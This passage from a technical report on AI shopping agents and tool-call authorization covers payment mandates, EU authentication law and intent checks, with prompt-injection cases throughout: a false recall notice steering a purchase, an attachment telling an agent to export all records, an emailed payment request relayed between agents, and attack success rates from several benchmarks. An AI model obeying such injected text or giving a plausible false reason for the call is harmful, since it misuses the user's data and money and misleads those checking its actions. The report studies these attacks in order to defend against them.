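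A smaller *S* helps against both attacks. With only the €179 shoe on the list, the false recall notice could delay the purchase but not redirect it. The customer could also ask for the cheapest acceptable pair, but AP2 has no built-in limit for this, and a merchant could not check it without knowing its competitors' prices. For expensive goods, it is probably better for the agent to do the research while she is away and ask her to approve the final choice.

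A seller who knows the customer's maximum can also exploit it without deceiving anyone. AP2 keeps the price limit out of the checkout mandate, so Merchant A doesn't learn that she would pay €249.99. However, AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor, and the processor receives the payment mandate, which contains the limit. By then the merchant has signed a price for the current order, but it could charge her more next time.

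### Verifiable Intent and selective disclosure

Mastercard developed a closely related format with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft specification, version 0.1, that arranges the approval in layers:

| Layer | Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Customer's email address, last four card digits, her device's public key | About a year |
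| 2, customer present | Customer's device | Final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, customer absent | Customer's device | Limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, customer absent | Agent | Final payment for the network, final cart for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one. Anyone who trusts the credential provider can therefore follow the signatures from the provider to the customer's device and from there to the agent. The third layer consists of two records that contain the same hash of the checkout, so a network can verify that the payment belongs to the cart the merchant received.

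The second layer's long lifetime suits an agent that waits for a price to fall, but it also gives an attacker up to 30 days to manipulate that agent, compared with an hour in AP2's example. The third layer's short lifetime protects the final order but not the agent's earlier decisions.

Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent use selective disclosure to hide details from companies that do not need them. Suppose the customer allows purchases from three shops. Her device hashes each shop's entry together with a random value, called a salt, and signs the hashes instead of the entries. When the agent buys from Merchant A, it reveals only that shop's entry and salt. Merchant A recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed mandate, so it knows that she allowed the purchase, but it cannot read the other two entries.

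There are few shoe shops, so without the salt, Merchant A could hash every competitor's name and look for matches. Even with the salt, it can count the hashes and learn that the user allowed two other merchants, so AP2 permits the trusted surface to add decoy hashes.

Selective disclosure hides information that an honest merchant doesn't need, but it leaves each company with only part of the evidence. The network can see that €239 went to Merchant A, while Merchant A can see which shoes it sold. Somebody has to combine these records to check whether the whole purchase was correct.

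Mastercard's format also may not enforce the customer's shoe size. When the agent buys, software enforces limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but product names, brands, colours and sizes are informational. If the list of allowed items uses a separate stock number for each size, an order for size 42 should fail. If one number covers every size of the shoe, the words "size 43" do not stop the order, though she can cite them to argue for a refund.

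### American Express and EMVCo

American Express's Intent Intelligence framework centres on the bank that issued the card. The Paypers describes four stages. First, the agent submits the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and maximum budget, and the customer authenticates and approves them. The system then creates an identifier for the instructions and a token that represents the main limits. Next, the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that it uses in place of the card number. Finally, American Express can compare the purchase with the stored instructions when it decides whether to allow the payment.

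The issuer therefore knows the limits before the agent buys anything. If Merchant A requests €400 under a limit of €249.99, American Express can refuse. A request for €239 for the wrong shoes is harder to catch, because an ordinary card payment does not list the goods. According to American Express's *The next generation of commerce*, the company planned a separate service for cart details, but the service's specification was still under development in April 2026.

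EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has concentrated on approvals that last for some time. In September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for Intent Services, which would let card companies, merchants and others register a customer's instructions, look them up and update their status.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent spends $70 at each of three shops, a $95 purchase at a fourth would bring the total to $305. The signature on her mandate would still be valid, but the purchase would exceed the limit. The fourth shop cannot detect this from the mandate alone, because it depends on how much the agent spent at the other three.

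A shared record that checks and updates the total in a single step would solve both that problem and the case of the agent that orders shoes from two merchants at once. It would also accumulate information about people's shopping plans and become a target for attackers. An outage could stop purchases or force merchants to accept them without checking. EMVCo presents the service as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent.

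These schemes are at different stages, and a published specification does not mean that customers can use it:

| Scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| AP2 | Published specification, version 0.2. The sample code imitates payment providers and moves no real money |
| Verifiable Intent | Draft with sample code. In March 2026 Mastercard planned to build it into its Agent Pay service within months |
| Intent Intelligence | Framework released on 13 October 2026, with no live integrations at the time |
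| Intent Services | Draft framework, with public comments due by 30 September 2026. Nobody has to adopt it |

Fourez (2026) describes the plan for Agent Pay in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. According to ABC Money, American Express told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations.

### Whether an earlier signature satisfies European law

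If the customer is present, an AP2 purchase can fit the dynamic linking rule well. She sees the amount (€239) and the payee (Merchant A) on a trusted surface, and her signature covers both. Her bank still has to confirm that her approval counts as strong authentication and that the bank can rely on whoever carried out the check.

If the user is absent, she has signed only a price range and perhaps a list of shops. Article 5 requires a code specific to the amount and the payee she agreed to. Whether her mandate is enough depends mainly on who starts the payment, and European law allows more than one answer.

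On the strict reading, the agent is the customer's tool, much like a browser. She is paying Merchant A remotely, so the bank must use strong authentication for a €239 payment to that merchant. Her fingerprint from two weeks earlier cannot be specific to a price that nobody knew then, and the agent's key is not evidence that she is present. The EBA allows flexible timing for the code, but she would still have to know the amount and the payee before the payment became final.

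The permissive reading treats the purchase as a merchant-initiated payment, which needs strong authentication only when the customer sets up the mandate. The merchant can then send the charge while she is absent, as already happens with subscriptions.

This argument's weak point is that she gave her mandate to an agent and not to Merchant A, which may not have known of her until the order arrived. The agent chose the shop, the shoes and the time of purchase. Since the exception does not apply if the customer helps to start the payment, a court or regulator would have to decide whether her agent's actions count as hers. AP2 describes the agent as approving the purchase on her behalf, which favours the strict reading. The permissive reading is more convincing if the mandate names a single merchant that accepted it when she signed.

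She could also let Merchant A place a hold of €249.99 on her card, as a hotel does, and the merchant could later charge €239. But she would have to choose the merchant in advance, and she couldn't use that money while she waited for the price to fall.

A bank may be able to avoid the question by using the exemption for low-risk payments, or the one for trusted payees if Merchant A is on her list. But it would then bear the cost of an unauthorised payment, so it may prefer not to use either exemption for a new kind of buyer with no fraud history.

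Article 85a of the planned Payment Services Regulation comes closest to a mandate of this kind because it allows later amounts to vary. However, it covers only repeated credit transfers under an agreement with the payee, so it might suit a monthly grocery delivery from one shop, but not an agent that searches several shops for one pair of shoes.

The technical specifications do not resolve this. Mastercard describes its references to European payment law as informational and does not claim compliance. Until regulators decide, the safest method for a European bank is to bring the customer back when the price falls, show her the price of €239 and the merchant's name, Merchant A, and ask for her fingerprint. This is less convenient for her, and she may miss the offer if she doesn't answer in time.

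### When the customer disputes the purchase

In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from errors by AI agents. The terms published so far are incomplete and describe future protection for US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. An eligible error is a purchase that deviates from those instructions. The customer must first start a return with the merchant where possible, and American Express would then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges caused by the error.

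A user has a straightforward claim if the instructions specified size 43 and the agent ordered size 42. American Express warns it may refuse claims where the request was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

If the instruction is "size 43, below €250", a reviewer can decide whether any purchase belongs to *S*. But two reviewers can disagree about "the best running shoes below €250", because one cares about cushioning and the other about weight. American Express would also have trouble distinguishing an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. If every disappointed buyer could claim, the protection would amount to a right of return at the card company's expense.

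Laurence Booth of Trust Payments made much the same point to ABC Money, including about requests for something that is "good value". Some of these requests can be reworded to make them testable. For example, "the highest-rated shoe on a named review site on the day of purchase" has a definite answer if somebody saves that day's ratings. But the rewording changes what the user asked for, and sellers can manipulate ratings too.

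On a plain reading, the terms also would not protect the customer in the case of the false recall notice. The €249 shoes were on her list and below her limit, so the purchase did not deviate from her authenticated instructions. She could still return the shoes or use the ordinary dispute process. A survey by the payments company NMI, which ABC Money also cites, found that 60% of respondents worried about an agent overspending and 58% about it buying the wrong item. A mandate addresses overspending well, but it addresses wrong purchases only as far as the customer can describe the right item in advance.

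In a dispute under AP2, an investigator collects both mandates and both receipts, recomputes the hashes and checks the limits again. How much this settles depends on the complaint:

| Complaint | What the signed records can settle |
|---|---|
| "I set a limit of €250 and the agent paid €400" | Almost everything, because the limit and the price are both in the records |
| "The agent ordered from a shop I had not allowed" | The same, if the shop's identity in the records is correct |
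| "I never approved this mandate" | Which key signed it, but not who was holding the phone or what she read |
| "The shop sent different shoes" | What the shop promised, but not what was in the box |
| "I asked for wide shoes and the agent left that out" | What the agent wrote in the mandate, but not what she told it |
| "These are not the best shoes" | Very little |

Complaints like the one about wide shoes are likely to be common, because the agent translates a conversation into stock numbers and limits, and the mandate records the result. AP2 deliberately keeps the conversation private, so the merchant and the bank have no copy. The agent's provider may have one, but it could be responsible for the mistake and has an interest in how people interpret the conversation. If the provider also signed the mandate on the customer's behalf, it is the source of both main pieces of evidence.

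A trusted surface can reduce such disputes by showing the mandate in words the customer can compare with her request, such as "one pair, size 43, standard width, no more than €249.99 including delivery". Her signature is then better evidence that she accepted the agent's interpretation, and it counts against her even if she approved the text without reading it.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave the rules for resolving disputes to others. AP2 doesn't yet specify how a bank that has the payment mandate can automatically obtain the matching checkout mandate, or how long anyone must keep the records. If Merchant A has deleted its copy and the agent's provider has closed, the bank can show that the customer's agent paid €239 for a cart with a particular hash, but not that the cart contained shoes.

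## Checking an AI agent's tool calls against a declared intent

A purchase has a price, a payee and a list of goods, so a payment mandate can limit all three. Most of an AI agent's work has no such standard form. A bookkeeping agent may read records, create entries, delete duplicates and export a whole year of data. It does each of these through a tool call, a request to run a named function with particular arguments. Its access permissions usually cover all four actions because its owner sometimes needs each one. When the owner asks only for a summary, the server has to determine that an export is not part of the job.

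Several designs from 2026 compare each tool call with the user's "intent". Suppose she types "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50". The word "intent" could then refer to any of four things:

- her words, as she typed them
- a program's interpretation of those words, such as the action "create", yesterday's date and the number 23.50
- the reason the agent gives for a call, such as "adding the expense the user mentioned"
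- the limits that the server enforces, such as one new entry of at most 23.50

All four can differ. For example, the interpreting program can lose the decimal point, and the limits can leave out the date. None of the four is what she had in mind, which no server can observe. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) define intent by the content of the user's request rather than by her state of mind.

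### Why an agent's own reason cannot authorize its call

Suppose the user asks for a summary of an attachment, and the attachment contains an instruction to export all records. This is prompt injection, and the agent may obey it by calling the export tool. If the server requires a reason for the call, the agent can state that the user needs the full records for her summary. The attacker's text influenced both the call and the reason, so a plausible reason is no evidence that she wanted the export. The server can keep the reason for a later investigation, or refuse a call whose reason contradicts the request, but it should never allow a call because of the reason.

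*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way around authorization. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarize the invoices in her inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finances. The payment service pays because the credential it receives is valid. It can confirm which agent made the call but has no way to tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

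Developers can train models to resist such text, but an attacker can try many times. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. If each attempt against the most resistant model has an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is

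1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Keeping an agent's credentials away from its language model also helps, because injected text then cannot make the model reveal them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving the model access to them. However, a manipulated model can still cause the program around it to make a harmful call with those credentials, so the server has to check the call itself.

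### How an intent certificate works

Zhu and Wang place a gateway between the agent and the application's data. For each request, the gateway creates an intent certificate, a short-lived record that limits which tool calls it will accept. For the new entry, the certificate would contain roughly this:

```
request:          hash of the user's message
allowed actions:  create
limits:           one entry, dated yesterday, amount at most 23.50
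valid for:        this user, this app, this key
expires:          in five minutes
```

The gateway uses it as follows:

1. It takes the request only from the user's own authenticated message. The agent may read attachments, web pages, tool results and its long-term memory, but text from these sources cannot add anything to the certificate.
2. A program derives the limits from the message. It can use fixed rules, a language model or both.
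3. The gateway removes unnecessary tools from the list that the agent's model sees. For this request, it hides the tools for exporting and deleting.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate. It also checks the ordinary access permissions.
5. It then executes the call, saves it as a draft for somebody to review, asks for confirmation or clarification, or refuses.

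A manipulated agent may know the name of a hidden tool and call it anyway, so the gateway needs step 4 as well as step 3. Step 4 also catches calls to a permitted tool with the wrong arguments.

Some requests need more than one certificate. If the user writes "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", a single certificate for the whole request would let the agent delete a record before she approves it. The gateway therefore issues a certificate for reading first, and a second for deletion after she approves a record.

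Expiry limits how long a manipulated agent can exploit a certificate. Zhu and Wang want certificates to expire after a set time, a set number of conversation turns or a completed action, but their prototype implements only the time limit. Within the five minutes, the certificate alone would not stop the agent from creating the 23.50 entry twice. The gateway also needs a single-use rule or an idempotency key, which the underlying system, OpenPort, supports.

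For a risky action, such as deleting record `rec-123`, the gateway runs a preflight check first. It works out what the deletion would affect without deleting anything, and computes a hash tied to the call's arguments. If the agent then changes the target to `rec-124`, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the call. An optional check detects whether the record has changed since the preflight.

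The preflight hash does not replace the certificate. If the agent proposes `rec-124` from the start, the hash matches at execution because nothing has changed since the preflight. Only the certificate, which names `rec-123`, stops the deletion.

### A request for 23.50 and a call for 2,350

Suppose the agent answers the request for a 23.50 entry by calling `resource.create` with the amount 2350. It may have dropped the decimal point, or converted the amount to cents even though the tool expects whole units.

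The access permissions allow the call, because the agent may create entries. The tool is on the visible list, and 2350 is a valid number. The certificate, however, requires

amount ≤ 23.50 + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for rounding. Since 2,350 is far above this, the gateway refuses and returns an error stating that the arguments exceed the limit. It has to know which unit the tool uses. If the tool really does expect cents, 2350 is correct, and the gateway should convert it before comparing.

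An upper limit would still allow an entry for 2.35, which is just as wrong in a set of accounts as one that is too large. This follows from Zhu and Wang's formal model, in which limits that allow one effect must also allow every smaller one. The rule suits an export of at most 100 rows, where fewer rows are safer. For a ledger entry, the gateway should instead require the amount argument to equal 23.50, which makes this part of the certificate an exact approval.

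### Why narrowing is guaranteed but a correct match is not

Let *P* be the calls that the agent's access permissions allow, *C* the calls that the certificate allows, and *U* the calls that fit the user's request. The gateway accepts only calls in both *P* and *C*. It follows that

*P* ∩ *C* ⊆ *P*,

whatever *C* contains. Even if an attacker controls the program that writes the certificate, he cannot use it to give the agent an export permission it did not already have. This guarantee requires only that the gateway works correctly and that every call goes through it.

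The user needs a stronger result:

*P* ∩ *C* ⊆ *U*.

This holds only if the certificate is correct. If the interpreting program records 2,350 instead of 23.50, or leaves out the amount, *C* includes the wrong entry and the gateway accepts it. The first guarantee does not help, because the wrong entry was always within the agent's permissions.

The gateway must also predict a call's effects correctly. If the tool that creates entries also emails each one to a supplier, but its description does not mention this, the gateway would accept a call with an effect the user never requested, even if the certificate were perfect.

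Zhu and Wang prove the stronger result assuming that the certificate and the predicted effects are both sound. The proof is useful because it identifies what developers must get right, but it cannot show that a program has understood an English sentence.

### Tests with correct certificates

To test the gateway separately from the interpretation, Zhu and Wang ran 176 tasks without a language model: 102 ordinary requests and 74 attacks or ambiguous requests. They wrote the task templates themselves and supplied the correct certificate for each task. The baseline was OpenPort alone, which checks permissions and saves risky actions as drafts.

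| Outcome | OpenPort alone | With correct certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous tasks with an unnecessary high-risk tool visible or a wrong call accepted | 74 of 74 | 0 of 74 |
| Unsafe actions executed | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary requests completed immediately | 44 of 102 | 44 of 102 |
| Ordinary requests sent for review | 58 of 102 | 44 of 102 |
| Ordinary requests answered with a question | 0 of 102 | 14 of 102 |

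The baseline already had no unsafe executions, so the certificates did not prevent any completed harm in this test, even though the first row looks like a complete success. The measure also counts a task as a failure if an unnecessary high-risk tool is merely visible, and OpenPort alone does not hide tools based on the request.

The number of drafts is more informative. OpenPort alone saved 132 drafts, 58 for ordinary requests and 74 for attacks or ambiguous tasks. With certificates, it saved only 44, all for ordinary requests, so reviewers would have had far fewer bad drafts to catch. But certificates also led to 14 more questions to users, some of them reasonable because Zhu and Wang had deliberately left details out of some ordinary requests.

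A smaller test of 12 tasks switched the components on and off. Five tasks were ordinary and seven were attacks or ambiguous.

| Protection | Unsafe actions executed | Ordinary tasks completed without review | Unnecessary high-risk tools shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 33 |
| OpenPort alone | 1 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 33 |
| Hidden tools only | 2 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
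| Check of arguments and effects only | 0 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 33 |
| Hidden tools and the check | 0 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Both, plus OpenPort | 0 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 0 |

Checking arguments and effects stopped every unsafe action by itself. OpenPort missed a call with an enlarged amount because it rated the call as only medium risk. Hiding tools could not stop such a call either, since the agent needed that tool for the task.

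Seven attacks are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern fits how the components work. Hiding tools is still useful with real models because they then propose fewer bad calls. In a separate test of three models on 54 attack tasks each, it reduced the rate of unsafe proposals from 50–93% to 44–70%, depending on the model.

### Tests with certificates written by language models

In the main test with language models, the models wrote the certificates and chose the tool calls. Zhu and Wang again wrote the tasks. They ran each of the 34 tasks three times with each of three models, for a total of 306 trials.

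| Model | Unsafe drafts | Unsafe actions executed | Ordinary requests completed | Useful drafts for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 of 66 (0.2424) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 of 66 (0.0909) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 18 of 66 (0.2727) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| All | 40 of 198 | 0 | 0 of 108 | 36 of 108 |

An unsafe draft is a saved proposal that does not fit the user's request, such as an entry for 2,350 in a reviewer's queue. The draft has not changed the accounts, but a reviewer who approves it will put the wrong amount in the books. The gateway accepted such a draft in about one in eleven to one in four of the attack or ambiguous trials (rates of 0.0909 to 0.2727), but these rates do not measure how often harm was completed.

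The resulting harm would depend on how often reviewers approve unsafe drafts. If they approved 43.3% of them, the rate for prompts with exact details in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, about 9% of the attack or ambiguous trials would end in a harmful action (40/198 × 43.3%). This is only a rough illustration because the two studies used different tasks.

The system had no unsafe executions, but it also did not fully complete any ordinary request, and a gateway that refused everything would have had the same result. In 67 of the 108 ordinary trials, the model produced a malformed tool call. Zhu and Wang also did not run the same models without certificates, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the certificates and how much from OpenPort's drafts.

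Amounts were the main weakness. Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 involved an enlarged amount that the certificate limited too loosely or not at all. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led to a proposal that looked like an ordinary new entry. A further test with 12 tasks modelled on published benchmarks showed the same weakness. The gateway accepted none of the six prompt-injection trials, but it accepted all three trials with an enlarged amount.

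On 55 requests, the three models correctly identified the kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the records it was limited to only 18% to 58% of the time. All three are open-weight and well behind the best models available in late 2026, which may do better.

A stricter gateway could refuse any certificate that lacks a clear limit. Zhu and Wang applied such rules to the recorded trials, which cut unsafe drafts from 40 to none and useful drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote the rules after seeing the failures, so they would probably get worse results on new tasks.

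### Declaring the intent for a whole session

An alternative is to state the limits before the agent starts work. In Muruaga's design, whoever starts a session declares its objective, the resources the agent may use, the types of action it may take and anything off limits. A server outside the agent signs this declaration and checks every call against it. The agent cannot change the declaration, so text it reads later cannot give it more authority.

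Muruaga's server also tracks what the agent has done in the session. An agent may need permission to read confidential documents and permission to send email, but together these let it leak the documents. Once the agent has read a confidential document, the server can block external email, even though the agent has permission to send it. Zhu and Wang's certificates have no equivalent rule for combinations of actions.

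However, the session intent contains no amounts, so if the declaration allows new ledger entries, a call for 2,350 is as acceptable as one for 23.50. For actions with a high impact score, the server requires a single-use approval token tied to a hash of the action and its arguments. This prevents the agent from changing an approved 23.50 to 2,350. But if the agent requests approval for 2,350 in the first place, the approver has to notice that the amount is wrong.

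Muruaga tested the design assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work, banking, travel booking and messaging.

| Type of attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to the attacker | 75% to 100%, depending on the tasks | 0% |
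| Deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing calendars, payments or other records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In total, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event when the user had asked for one. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the design blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded. Checking the tool calls' arguments might have caught some of them.

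The protection against data theft also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the InjecAgent data thefts succeeded. An attacker can also get around the list by having the agent read a document in one session and send it in another.

The drop in completed user tasks was moderate, at 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving the high-impact calls and 13.9 points when the server refused them. Both results are much better than Zhu and Wang's zero completions, but the tasks and models differed, so the comparison does not show which design is more practical.

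Even when the intent is declared in advance, a person or program still has to interpret what the user wants and translate it into resource names and action types. For the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga set up a program that turned requests into declarations using keywords for each group of tasks.

### Tokens that limit tool arguments

If the limits are in the access token, any server that receives the token can check them. Several people have proposed this in Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents that may change or expire.

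Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, builds on the RFC 9396 format. A token names the tools an agent may call and sets conditions on their arguments. An agent that passes part of its job to another agent can create a narrower token for it without contacting the authorization server:

1. The user's main agent receives a token for creating entries of up to 500.
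2. It creates a second token for a helper agent, with a limit of 23.50.
3. The helper calls the tool with the amount 2350 and signs the call with its own key.
4. The server verifies both tokens, sees that 2,350 exceeds the limit and refuses.

The server also checks that the second token is no broader than the first. This lets it verify narrowing across several agents, but does not ensure that the narrower limit is correct. If the main agent itself misread the request, it can give the helper a limit of 500.

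In IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), the agent writes a structured proposal and sends it to the authorization server without the user's original words. The user confirms the proposal, and the server issues a token for it. The March version lets the agent add a hash of the user's prompt, or another reference to it, so that the server can show the prompt beside the proposal, which could help the user notice if the agent misread it. The hash alone does not show that the proposal matches the prompt.

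The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) puts a policy, written as a small program in the language Rego, into the authorization details. One example allows an agent to add an item to a shopping cart if the amount is at most 50. The server runs the policy for each call. A policy language can express limits that a fixed list of fields cannot, but the software that requests access also submits the policy. Somebody has to check that the policy contains the limits the user wanted before approving it, and most users cannot read Rego.

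The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of this checking to developers. According to Zhu and Wang, its June 2025 version describes how to authorize access to a server but has no standard check of what a particular call would do. Zehavi's slides mention a change to MCP that would let a server specify exactly which approval an agent lacks, though the user or a policy would still have to grant it.

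| Design | Who sets the limits | Does it stop the call for 2,350? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent certificate | A program that interprets each request | Yes, if it recorded the right amount |
| Session intent | Whoever starts the session | No, unless the call needs approval and the approver notices |
| Attenuating token | The first issuer, then each agent that passes it on | Yes, if a token in the chain has the right limit |
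| Confirmed proposal | The agent, with the user's confirmation | Only if the user confirmed 23.50 and the server compares the amount |
| Rego policy | The program that requests access | Yes, if the policy has the right limit |

### Why a signature cannot prove that a person intended a call

Suppose a user signs the instruction "tidy up my duplicate records", and her agent deletes `rec-124`. She later objects that it was not a duplicate. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two things that her signature might show. It can prove that somebody with her key signed the instruction. It cannot prove that she understood and intended this deletion, for the following reasons:

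1. She signed the instruction before anyone had proposed deleting `rec-124`.
2. The agent got from the instruction to the deletion through a language model's reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record.
3. An honest agent that made a mistake and an agent that obeyed an attacker could both have deleted `rec-124` under the same instruction. Her signature would be equally valid in both cases.

Signing each handover of a person's authorization between agents does not show whether an action fits that person's intent. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol that records the authorization and each later handover in a signed chain, but it leaves the check against intent to the application. In the protocol's first version, one issuer signs every step, so a signature shows only that the issuer recorded the handover, not that a particular agent made it.

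Secure hardware has the same limit. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an agent that runs in a protected part of a processor. The hardware can prove that nobody has altered the agent's code, but prompt injection changes only what the agent reads. The proof therefore remains valid even when an attacker is directing the agent.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, go further and call "verified intent" a category error, because a system can check a call against a budget, both before and after the call, but can never check it against what the user had in mind. Even the user's later feedback may show only what she was willing to tolerate. They accept that the cryptography in Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent is sound but think the name could mislead users and regulators. They want systems to report a definite pass or fail for the rules and, separately,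 an openly uncertain estimate of whether the call fits the user's wishes.

They are right that this estimate can never be proof, but it can still be strong evidence. If the user typed 23.50 and the agent entered 2,350, anyone can see the mistake by comparing the two numbers. A request like "tidy up my duplicate records" is much harder to check, because two people could disagree about which records to delete. The estimate also needs a threshold for refusing a call, and Bhatia and Neuman admit that developers have no reliable record of true intent to base one on. They would require more confidence before allowing actions that are harder to reverse.

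### Asking the user to confirm each call

The most direct response is to show the user the exact call and have her sign it. If she sees "delete `rec-124`" and approves it, her signature covers the deletion itself. The model's reasoning then matters much less, because she has judged the call it produced. For the ledger entry, she would see 2,350 and could refuse.

This answers the first objection and makes the second far less important, but it does not prove that she understood the call, since a record number may mean nothing to her. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the prompt show the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. It should also let her edit the arguments or narrow the permission. If the prompt showed `rec-124` beside the record it supposedly duplicates, her approval would be much better evidence that she understood.

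Because of approval fatigue, confirmation works best for a small number of important calls. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests that users approve rules for routine actions instead. The agent acts freely within the rules, asks about calls at their boundary, and stops or refers calls outside them to someone. But for routine actions, the user's signature again covers only the rules.

The timing of the question matters too. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then sends the application documents. When the letting agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification, a security monitor stops the process. This protects the user's data, but she loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to accept the demand. The agent would do better to find out which documents the agency wants before it pays, and to let the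 user decide if the agency later asks for more.

### Proving that a call stays within the limits

Another response is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that an action satisfies a stated condition. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof to selected actions before a server accepts them. The server would not have to trust the agent's reasoning, because a hijacked agent could not produce a valid proof for an action that violates the condition.

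Such a proof adds little for the ledger entry, because the server can compare 2,350 with 23.50 itself. It would be more useful for a condition that takes a long calculation to check, such as whether a payment plan for 10,000 invoices follows every rule in a company's policy.

A server can check one proposed call against one clear limit, which may take a single comparison. A common objection relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. According to Bhatia and Neuman, Shi and colleagues use the theorem to argue that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour for all inputs. This limits certifying an agent in advance, but it does not prevent the server from checking a single call. Bhatia and Neuman do not base their own argument on the theorem.

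The more serious problem is that the proof shows only that a call satisfies the condition, not that the condition expresses what the user wanted. If a program incorrectly translates her request into "amount at most 2,350", the agent can produce a valid proof for the wrong entry. An incorrect intent certificate has the same weakness.

The two replies work better together. The user could approve the condition in plain words, such as "one entry, dated yesterday, for exactly 23.50", and the server could then verify a proof that the call satisfies it. This condition fixes all the details that matter to her, so approving it is practically the same as approving the call. A condition such as "delete records with the same date, amount and supplier" leaves more room for error. The server can establish that `rec-124` meets it, but two identical taxi fares on the same day would meet it too, and she may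 have wanted to keep both.
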